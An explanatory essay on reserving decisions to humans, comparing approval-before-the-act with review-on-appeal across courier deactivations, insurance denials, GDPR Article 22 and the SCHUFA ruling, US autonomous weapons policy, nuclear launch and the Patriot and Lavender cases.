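# Reserving decisions to humans: decision before the act or review on appeal

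## The two forms and what it means for a decision to be correctable

Insurers, platforms and public offices use software to make decisions about people, such as whether a plan pays for a scan, a post stays online or a courier keeps an account. Lawmakers who want humans to keep some control over these decisions have used two kinds of rule. A human-decision rule lets an act take effect only after a human has decided on it, as some rules on weapons and on dismissing platform workers do. A human-review rule lets a system decide and entitles the affected person to have a human re-examine the decision afterwards, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a Colorado law on AI do. In both cases, lawmakers assume that the system will sometimes be wrong. The timing of the human's involvement affects which mistakes people find and how much a remedy can still repair.

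Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe much the same divide with two images. Required approval is a gate, since no decision comes out without the human. A power to intervene is a switch that lets a human stop or change a process that runs by itself. An older scale of automation levels puts the two side by side. At level 5 the computer acts if a human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that this one step changes the human's role in kind. A human-review rule does not quite fit their scheme, because their switch works either before a decision takes effect or on the system's later behaviour, whereas a reviewer on appeal reopens a single decision that has already taken effect.

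### One courier under both rules

A courier delivers meals for an app. On Monday morning the platform's fraud model compares her phone's location with her delivery confirmations, finds six orders she marked as delivered from 300 metres away, and flags her account for closure. The model is wrong because the map pin for one large housing estate is at the wrong gate.

Under a human-decision rule, the proposal goes into a queue and her account stays open. On Wednesday an employee opens the file, looks at the location data, finds no customer complaints, and refuses. If he had agreed, the platform would have closed the account only then. The platform has to take the initiative throughout, because it can't remove her without assigning an employee to the file. It also has a record of who decided each proposal, when, and what they answered, including refusals, so it can count how often its staff disagree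 with the model.

Uber says that a human review always comes before it deactivates (closes or blocks) a courier's account in France. *AllotNet* (2026) applies the same idea to humanitarian aid, with a model for ranking households that need help. The paper lets the system line up cases for human review but adds, "It may not reject anyone on its own," so only the harmful outcome has to wait for a human.

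Under a human-review rule, the system closes the courier's account on Monday morning and sends her a notice. She is out of work from that moment, and it is up to her to read the notice, find out how to appeal, gather any evidence that she was at the right door, and file it. Under Uber's *Seattle Deactivation Challenge Procedure Policy*, for example, a courier has 90 days to start a challenge, a member of staff reviews the account and anything she adds, and within 14 days the company sends her a written statement with its evidence. Grubhub's *Supporting our Delivery Partners, One Mile at a Time* likewise promises that a real person will review appeals. If she wins, the platform reopens the account. The system logs every closure, but humans give reasons only for the closures that somebody contests.

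The two rules differ most when nobody acts. Under the human-decision rule, the courier keeps working if the employee never gets to the file, and so does a courier who really did steal six dinners. Under the human-review rule, the courier's account stays closed unless she appeals, and no human ever looks at it if she doesn't.

A platform can cut off a courier's income without closing her account. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a set of slides, says the company may put accounts on temporary hold while it checks a report. If a rule requires a human decision only for the final closure, a hold can begin before any human has decided on it. Whether the rule covers holds depends on how it defines deactivation. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* page counts a temporary block as a deactivation.

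### What correctability includes

Correctability is the ability to find a wrong decision, undo its effects and change the system that produced it. A rule can serve one of these well and another badly.

Under the human-decision rule, the employee has to find the model's mistakes, and the danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Suppose the model sends him 100 proposals, of which 10 are wrong, and a careful reader of the files alone would catch 8. If he catches only 3 after seeing the model's recommendations, five more couriers lose their accounts because of automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm.

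A reviewer who hears appeals can defer to the system just as easily, so the quality of the review matters as much as its existence. Meaningful review is re-examination by a trained person who looks at the evidence, has authority to change the result and does not simply defer to the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has published similar conditions for people who oversee automated decisions. According to a law firm's digest, Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight* (2025), these people need the power to override the system without fear of repercussions and enough information to judge its decisions. In Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), couriers and drivers generally had to appeal through an app or by email to call-centre staff who had little authority to overturn decisions.

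GDPR Article 22 applies to solely automated decisions, meaning those reached without meaningful human involvement. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, interprets "solely" this way. If an employee approves 500 closures in a morning, every one may therefore still count as solely automated under Article 22.

Under the human-review rule, finding the mistake falls to the courier. She has one real advantage, because she knows which gate she stood at and the platform does not. But she can use it only if she knows that a decision exists, why the system made it and where to object. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists failures on exactly these points as the common obstacles. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas, 40 of whom had lost access to an account at least once, and over a third of those 40 could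 not work out how to appeal. (The sample was not random, so the share does not carry over to platform workers in general.)

Reopening an account does not undo all the effects of closing it. Human Rights Watch describes the case of Lucy M., whose only income came from the delivery app Favor. The company closed her account in November 2020 because it believed she had not made a delivery, and restored it a week later, after she had sent in photographs and location data. By then she had fallen behind on her rent. Back pay would have repaired part of that harm. According to Fair Work Center, a workers' organisation in Seattle, the remedies a wrongly deactivated worker there can claim include back pay and reinstatement. Sometimes even the simplest part of a reversal does not happen. The failed challenges classified in *Beyond Explanation* (2026) include those in which a bureau admits an error but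 does not update the record.

A rule on appeals can limit the damage in advance by giving an appeal suspensive effect, which means the decision does not take effect while the appeal is pending. If the review takes 14 days, a courier can keep working during that time, whereas without suspensive effect she would lose two weeks' income even if she won. Suspensive effect does not help people who never appeal, and it does little for people whose requests were refused, since they have nothing yet to preserve. The Medicare Rights Center, a US advocacy group, cites federal inspectors' finding that 16 percent of appeals over admission to long-term care hospitals took ten days or more, and patients spent that time without the care they had requested.

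The last part of correctability is changing the system. Case correction fixes one wrong decision for one person, while system correction changes the system or rule that caused an error and reopens the other decisions it affected. When the platform gives our courier her account back, it has made a case correction. The map pin is still at the wrong gate, and the next courier who delivers to that estate will be subject to the same model. System correction would move the pin and reopen the accounts of everyone the platform has already shut out because the pin was misplaced.

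HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes an error in Medicare Advantage, the part of the US public health insurance programme that private insurers run. One insurer's software should have passed certain claims to staff so that they could pick the right taxpayer number, but a programming mistake prevented this. The software picked a wrong number, treated a physiotherapy provider as outside the insurer's network, and refused a claim for $108. The insurer discovered the error because of the inspectors' request for data, not through an appeal or an approval step. It then paid the claim, and reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims and that it was working on an automated fix.

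Case correction is much easier to see from the outside. In ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* (2026), a driver got her account back after the station's reporters took up her case, and Uber promised to review what had gone wrong and make appropriate changes. The driver knows she can drive again, but she has no way of telling whether Uber changed anything else.

### Why a high reversal rate is not an error rate

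Two figures describe how an appeal system works in practice. The contest rate is the share of adverse decisions that the people affected challenge. If a platform closes 1,000 couriers' accounts and 180 of those couriers appeal, the contest rate is 18 percent. The reversal rate is the share of challenged decisions that the reviewer changes. If the platform reopens 171 of those 180 accounts, the reversal rate is 95 percent.

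These percentages are real, though they come from nursing care. The HHS Office of Inspector General examined Medicare Advantage again in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024 on admission to skilled nursing facilities. It found that patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and that the insurers overturned 95 percent of those appealed.

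The reversal rate doesn't show that nearly all the refusals were wrong, because it covers only the decisions that were appealed. In the courier version, 180 of the 1,000 closures were appealed, and 95 percent of those were reversed. With that same reversal rate, the platform could have made as few as 171 mistakes, or about 17 percent, if it was right in the other 820 closures, and as many as 991 if it was wrong in all of them.

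That gap remains because there is little reason to think that the people who appeal resemble the people who don't. People with strong cases and good documents have more cause to appeal, which pushes the reversal rate above the true error rate. Time, money and know-how also affect who appeals, and they may have nothing to do with who is in the right. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines property-tax assessments in Cook County, which includes Chicago. Owners in neighbourhoods with more minority residents were less likely to appeal, but those who did won somewhat larger reductions. These owners may appeal only when the mistake is glaring, but the study could not observe over-assessment among owners who didn't appeal, so it treats the pattern as descriptive.

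Surveys of people who have lost accounts have the same problem. In the Human Rights Watch survey, nearly half of the deactivated workers said that the platform had eventually cleared them. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports a drivers' union survey in New York in which 95 percent of the 154 drivers who had appealed to Uber were still locked out. Uber and Lyft dispute that survey, and Lyft calls it unrepresentative. Both results could be accurate for the people who answered. A survey of platform workers may well reach those who got back in, and drivers who are still locked out have more reason to answer their union's survey.

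Measuring the error rate takes a different procedure. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests reviewing a set of cases more intensively than usual, and the US inspectors did this for their 2022 report. They drew a random sample of the refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and coding experts and, where needed, physicians read the files. Of the refused requests for prior authorisation (the insurer's consent before treatment), an estimated 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. The inspectors had earlier found that insurers overturned about 75 percent of the refusals appealed between 2014 and 2016. The years differ, and the 75 percent includes refused payments, but the gap is so wide that differences in who appeals probably explain much of it.

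The same sample shows what the appeals missed. Whenever someone had appealed the refusal of a request that met the rules, the insurer had given way, every time. Yet three months on, the insurers had reversed such refusals in only 3 percent of all cases. Roughly ten out of every thirteen still stood. (Not all of these were necessarily unlawful, because federal guidance was vague about how far insurers may add clinical criteria of their own.)

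Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that successful appeals still give a minimum number of errors, though not the total. Their argument is theoretical and uses no platform data. Let *F* be the number of posts wrongly removed and *R* the number of removals the platform reverses on appeal. If every reversed removal was a mistake on the original evidence, the reversed removals are a subset of the wrong ones, so *R* ≤ *F*, whoever appeals and for whatever reason. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of the removals, and had promised an error rate of at most 3 percent. Then at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong, and the platform missed its target.

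Platforms reverse some removals out of goodwill or because of new evidence. If a share *ε* of reversals does not correct genuine errors, the floor drops to (1 − *ε*)*R*, and in this example the finding holds unless *ε* exceeds 36.2 percent. A low number of reversals does not show that few removals were wrong, because the errors may be among the removals that nobody contested. "Wrong" here means wrong under the platform's own policy, so mistakes in the policy itself are not counted.

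### Combined forms and vague wording

A lawmaker or a company can use both rules at once. A platform could let its system impose a two-day hold, require an employee's decision before closing the account, and let the courier appeal that decision to a second employee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering oversight by stakes, with a human approving each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects a vulnerable person, monitoring the rest for exceptions, and reviewing overall performance. Its reason is that individual approval, the strongest form of control, is also the slowest and turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high.

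Legal texts and company policies often don't specify which form they mean. They usually say "human oversight", and *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that people invoke this phrase as a protection without examining what it involves. On Baum and Laux's analysis, oversight as such means a capacity to step in from outside, so a text that demands it does not thereby require a human to approve each decision, though many readers will assume it does. A quick test is whether the act can take effect if no human does anything. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) calls for oversight to be clearly defined and properly documented. A definition that left this question open would be of little use to a person affected by the decision, such as a courier.

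Company language has the same gap. Uber's 2023 slides state that the "vast majority" of decisions on account access "involve human reviews", without specifying whether the review comes before or after the driver loses access. Uber's (2026) deactivation policy for Colorado is partly clearer. Except in the most serious cases, drivers who lose access for more than seven days and cannot resolve the matter themselves can request a review, which is human review after the fact. The policy also promises that "manual reviews will always play a role", which would be true whether the reviews came before or after the loss of access.

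## Weapons and nuclear launch: decisions that no appeal can undo

An appeal works when a loss can be reversed or compensated. A courier who wins one can return to work, and the platform can pay her for the weeks she lost. Someone killed by a missile cannot appeal, and a reviewer who later finds that the strike was a mistake cannot restore anything. Weapons therefore seem a natural place to require a human decision before the act. The main US rule does not require a human decision for every shot, although many people assume that armed forces already require one.

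### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's internal policy on weapons that can find or attack targets by themselves. The department issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Its best-known clause requires engineers to design weapons with autonomous functions so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but the directive's glossary has no entry for "appropriate".

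The 2023 version changed little. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. The directive was due for review because the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The 2012 text, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The current definition drops the word "human", which matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

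Most of the directive concerns what happens before a weapon reaches the troops. Testers must try it under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to see what the system is doing and have clear procedures for switching it off.

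Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part both times. The officials check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both approvals in cases of urgent military need.

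The Department of Defense exempts many weapons from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment. It also exempts systems that defend a base, a ship or a deployed drone against incoming objects while an operator supervises. It is hard for outsiders to judge how the reviews work in practice. Nine months after the reissue, DefenseScoop (2023) found that the Pentagon was staying quiet about them, so the public could not tell how many weapons officials had refused, if any.

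### Where in the chain a human decides

Suppose an officer picks out an enemy air-defence radar in a photograph and sends a drone to destroy it. The drone may steer itself for the last 20 kilometres and choose the moment to strike, but it counts as semi-autonomous under the directive because a person selected the target.

Now suppose she sends the drone to a square ten kilometres wide, with orders to attack any radar of a certain model it finds there in the next half hour. The drone is then an autonomous weapon, because a model of equipment is a general class of target, and choosing a class does not count as selecting a target. An officer who picks a particular formation of tanks has selected a target, even if the weapon determines which tank to hit.

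In the radar hunt, senior officials approved the design, and the officer chose the area, the time and the type of target. Nobody chose the particular radar that the drone hit. If it was a civilian airport's radar with a similar signal, no human could have noticed before the explosion. The directive allows this. It requires a human decision before fielding for many autonomous weapons, and it requires a human to choose the target when the weapon is semi-autonomous, but it doesn't require a human to approve each engagement.

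Operator-supervised weapons fall in between. The operator can stop an engagement, but the weapon fires if she does nothing, so in Baum and Laux's terms her control is a switch rather than a gate.

Pentagon officials have described the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), one official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is hard to reconcile with the directive itself, which defines weapons able to attack "without further intervention by an operator" and sets out how to get them approved. The statement may be true in a looser sense, since some human always activates the weapon. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the mismatch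 between the official's statement and the directive is a fair example.

The directive also does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it arguably doesn't cover software that draws up a list of targets for an analyst. Such software can still set the pace of a campaign. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers work in parallel, so this average doesn't measure how long anyone considered each attack. But at that pace, a human could have approved every attack and still have relied almost entirely on what the software had prepared.

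### The order to revise it

President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required a review every year after that. Its stated aim is the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the memorandum places accountability for military AI within that chain rather than with outside regulators. The memorandum also expressly creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

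No press report of a new version could be found in early December 2026, three months after the deadline. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon approved a revision of a related document, its targeting doctrine, in April 2026 without announcing or publishing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV.

The doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is another step from gate to switch, here for the choice of what to attack. The stated reason is that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The same document warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply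 them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg in reply that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is about the present, so it can be true alongside the new chapter's description of what may come.

Congress may write part of the policy into law. The Senate's version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve, so it would give the directive's vague phrase the force of law. It would also turn some of the testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

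A Senate committee had approved its clauses on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the act was not yet final in October. Until Congress passes the act, the human-judgment clause remains a proposal, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

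Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to legislate on the human role in decisions to use force. The two views are compatible. An army has its own reasons to avoid weapons that malfunction, but a weapon that works as designed can still hit a target that a careful person would have spared.

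### Nuclear launch

The institution responsible for a mistaken air strike can't undo the harm, but it can investigate and do better next time. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill hundreds of thousands of people and bring retaliation within the hour, before anyone had found the error, and might leave no institution able to learn from it. This is why even governments that want more autonomy elsewhere have been willing to promise that a human will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

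The best-known promise came on 16 November 2024, when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House summary, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is a political statement, not a treaty. It provides for no inspections or penalties, does not define control, and does not legally bind either country's later leaders.

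In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. A president cannot repeal this policy by memorandum, but the clause uses "should", creates no offence, and provides no means of enforcement.

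Requiring "positive human actions" means that no missile launches unless a human acts. A system that retaliated automatically when it lost contact with the command posts would violate this principle, however accurate its sensors were.

The wording does less to protect the information that reaches the president. If a warning system wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles, a human still decides how to respond, but has a few minutes to do so. A framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024 covered this better, because it barred agencies from removing the human from actions critical to *informing* the president's decision on nuclear use as well as executing it. The framework accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, and NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". Unless a classified or internal Pentagon rule fills the gap, the broader protection appears to be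 gone.

The Senate bill, as NOTUS describes it, would prohibit the military from using AI to decide whether to deploy a nuclear weapon. That is stronger than a statement of policy, but it also addresses the decision itself, and much depends on what the president sees before making it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, a US system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, shows what can go wrong even where the case for automation is good. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets. On 23 March, one battery's system classified a British Tornado returning to base as an incoming anti-radar missile. The battery fired and killed both men on board. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

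Humans played different parts in the two cases, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons. The crew that hit the Tornado had seen the system's classification and decided to fire. In the F/A-18 case, the system was tracking what looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The order sounded like preparation, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

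Requiring a human to decide on each engagement might have saved the Navy pilot, but it would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because a human did decide to fire on them, relying on a wrong label and with very little time. Automation bias probably contributed. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

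The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would mark four friendly aircraft as targets over 40,000 flights. If the enemy fired ten missiles during those flights, more than a quarter of the system's alarms would be false. A crew that trusted the label because it was "99.99 percent accurate" would be overlooking the base rate, since friendly flights far outnumber missiles.

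### The reports on Israeli target lists

The Patriot crews had little time because something seemed to be flying at them. The Israeli army reportedly also made short checks of its target lists in Gaza, but without that pressure. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an article for the magazine +972, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds checking each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

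The army rejected this account and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal conditions. Nobody outside the army has been able to audit the files, so the public has only anonymous testimony and the army's denial.

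If the officers' figures are right, the 20-second checks were the result of a staffing choice, not the enemy's speed. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Thirty people could have given every name ten minutes in the same number of days, and an army at war can find 30 analysts. Ten minutes may still be too little for a decision to kill someone, and not every name on the list became a target.

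The article also reports that officers checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct, after which the army allowed wide use of the list. Random sampling is the right way to measure an error rate, as it was in the inspectors' study of insurance refusals, but here the army seems to have treated the result as permission. At a 10 percent error rate, a list of 1,000 names would include 100 people who should not be on it, and checking whether the target is male would catch almost none of the men marked by mistake.

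The procedure formally satisfies a human-decision rule, since a person approved each target before the strike. A courier might lose her platform account after a similar approval, but she could try to get it back, whereas the men on this list had no notice and no way to object. The contest rate would therefore have been zero whether the list was 99 percent right or 50 percent right.

### Speed against irreversibility

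People who defend automatic weapons usually start with the case of a mass attack. Suppose 30 drones will reach a ship within 60 seconds, and an operator needs five seconds to check and approve each shot. She can stop only 12 before the other 18 arrive. Requiring a human decision before anything happens did the courier little harm, because she kept working while her file waited. On the ship, the delay kills sailors, and an appeal can't undo those deaths either.

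Because a strike can't be undone, review afterward can't replace care beforehand. But this doesn't establish that a human must approve each shot, since the consequences of holding fire are sometimes irreversible too.

The directive's exemption for supervised defence applies this reasoning within limits. The system must protect something specific, such as a base or a ship, against a sudden or overwhelming attack. An operator must be able to intervene, and the targets must be equipment, not people. The last limit protects people less than it seems to, because crewed aircraft count as equipment.

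Officials now apply the same concern about delay to approving weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes September 2026 instructions on defences against drones. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may fire, but it makes refusing a request more work. Requiring a human decision protects people only if the person deciding can comfortably refuse.

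The number of decisions will probably grow as well. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for unmanned weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027, with cheap systems that it can build in large numbers. Approving each shot is much harder for an operator who supervises 50 drones than for one who flies a single drone.

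Some of the people who want humans to keep the decision to shoot have seen how badly humans can make it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to shoot, and they wounded two Rangers. He still argues that a machine should inform such a decision but never make it, because close combat calls for judgment about intent, such as whether a child crouching by a road is hiding or planting a bomb.

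His story doesn't quite prove this. He had human judgment, experienced soldiers and several sources of information, and he still got it wrong. He grants that an AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have led to a different outcome. The story better supports the argument for accountability. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. If a machine had picked the position, an investigator would have had to decide whether to hold responsible the officer who switched it on, the officials who approved it or the engineers who trained it.

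Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as open ocean or high-altitude sky. The Patriot's record is a reason for caution even there. The sky over Iraq was simple compared with a city street, but it was full of friendly aircraft, and the Patriot, tuned for a different mix of traffic, killed three airmen on its own side.

Accountability does not by itself protect the target. If an officer has 20 seconds and no information beyond the system's recommendation, naming him as the decision-maker only gives investigators someone to blame. Human approval can save lives only if the human stops strikes that the system got wrong. Suppose a system proposes *N* strikes, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the human stops a share *c* of the wrong ones. Then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong strikes go ahead. With 1,000 proposals and an error rate of 10 percent, a human who stops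 60 percent of the mistakes leaves 40, and one who stops 5 percent leaves 95. Appeals could correct some of the remaining errors if these were account closures, but they cannot undo a strike, so the law has to address the share of wrong strikes the human stops as well as whether a human was present.

Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of these decisions makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. If he is right, even a weapon that never missed could lead to more deaths, and better testing would not help.

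### What an investigation can and cannot correct

After a wrongful strike, investigators can still change the system. The Defense Science Board responded to the Patriot shootdowns by recommending more operator control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. Those changes may have protected later pilots, but they came too late for the airmen in the Tornado. The Navy pilot died ten days after them, before enough had changed to protect him.

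The directive is meant to make such corrections quicker. Before the Department of Defense fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also monitor for changes in its data or surroundings that could cause failures. If engineers later change its algorithms or targets so much that the original approval no longer covers it, senior officials must review it again.

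All of this depends on somebody noticing the mistake. Ramos learned of his mistake within moments because the men his platoon had hit had a radio. An air force notices when one of its jets doesn't return. Civilians killed by a bomb have no such channel, and their case may depend on surviving relatives, journalists, and whether the armed force that killed them is willing to investigate itself.

Early in the war with Iran, a US strike hit a girls' school beside a naval base in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. The Pentagon opened an investigation. NOTUS reports that the military had labelled the school as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Neither account establishes that an AI system chose the target, and an old label can mislead a human just as easily. If the data were at fault, investigators can correct the entry and then look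 for unchecked entries of the same age, some of which may be schools that have not been hit. This is the most valuable use of system correction with weapons, because it can reopen decisions before anyone carries them out.

The US military may not be well prepared for that work. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project, some of which identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. In February, the Pentagon office that helps teach staff its guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized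 posts.

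## GDPR Article 22: a ban with exceptions, and human review inside the exceptions

When a decision can be reversed, such as a refused loan or a closed account, lawmakers can require a human to take part in making it or offer human review afterwards. The GDPR does both. Article 22, which has applied since May 2018, requires a human to take part in important decisions but lists exceptions in which software may decide alone.

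### What the article requires

Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision to cancel someone's housing benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. Choosing which shoes to show a visitor to a shop's website would normally fall below the threshold.

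Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if an EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, paragraph 3 requires the controller (the organisation responsible for using the data) to at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 4 limits the use of sensitive data, such as health records, even where an exception applies.

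Suppose a bank uses software to assess loan applications. If no exception applies, the bank is under a human-decision rule: the software can only make recommendations, and an employee has to decide before the bank refuses anyone. If an applicant has explicitly consented to an automated decision, a human-review rule applies instead, so the software can refuse her and an employee looks at her file only if she asks. Widening an exception therefore moves people from the human-decision rule to the human-review rule.

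Article 22 gives few details about the right to review. The reviewer may work for the company that made the decision, because paragraph 3 provides for human intervention "on the part of the controller". Challenging a decision does not automatically suspend it. Another article of the GDPR gives the controller one month to respond to such requests, and up to two more months if they are complex or numerous.

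Paragraph 3 also covers only case correction. If the reviewer finds that the software misread one applicant's salary, the paragraph doesn't require the bank to look for other applicants with the same problem. The preamble calls for measures that correct the causes of inaccurate data and reduce the risk of error. But preambles consist of recitals, explanatory passages that can influence how courts interpret a law but, unlike its articles, are not binding, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

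### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers long disagreed about whether people have to invoke paragraph 1 for it to have any effect. If they do, a company can let software decide until somebody objects. This reading has some support in the text, since the paragraph is phrased as a "right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, just after the right to object. The other reading is that the paragraph prohibits solely automated decisions even if nobody objects. Europe's data protection authorities took that view in joint guidelines finalised in 2018.

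The exceptions are the best argument for reading paragraph 1 as a prohibition. If software could decide until somebody objected, a company would have little reason to obtain explicit consent beforehand. People who fall under the contract exception can already demand human intervention, so the exception would make almost no difference if paragraph 1 only gave everyone else the same right.

The answer matters most when few people complain. Suppose an insurer's software rejects 10,000 applications, no exception applies, and 50 applicants object. If people have to invoke the right, the insurer has 50 cases to deal with. If paragraph 1 is a prohibition, all 10,000 rejections were unlawful, and a regulator can intervene without a complaint.

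The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, chose the second reading in December 2023. In its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21), it called paragraph 1 "a prohibition in principle" and said a person does not need to invoke a breach individually.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses data about people to calculate how likely they are to repay a debt, and supplies the scores to lenders. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a person whom the court papers call OQ, a lender refused OQ a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete the entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret as business information. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

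The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ took the authority to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and the calculation was automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case, so the score significantly affected the applicant before anyone at the bank had acted.

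The Court also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not owe OQ an explanation of an automated decision, and the bank could hardly provide one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

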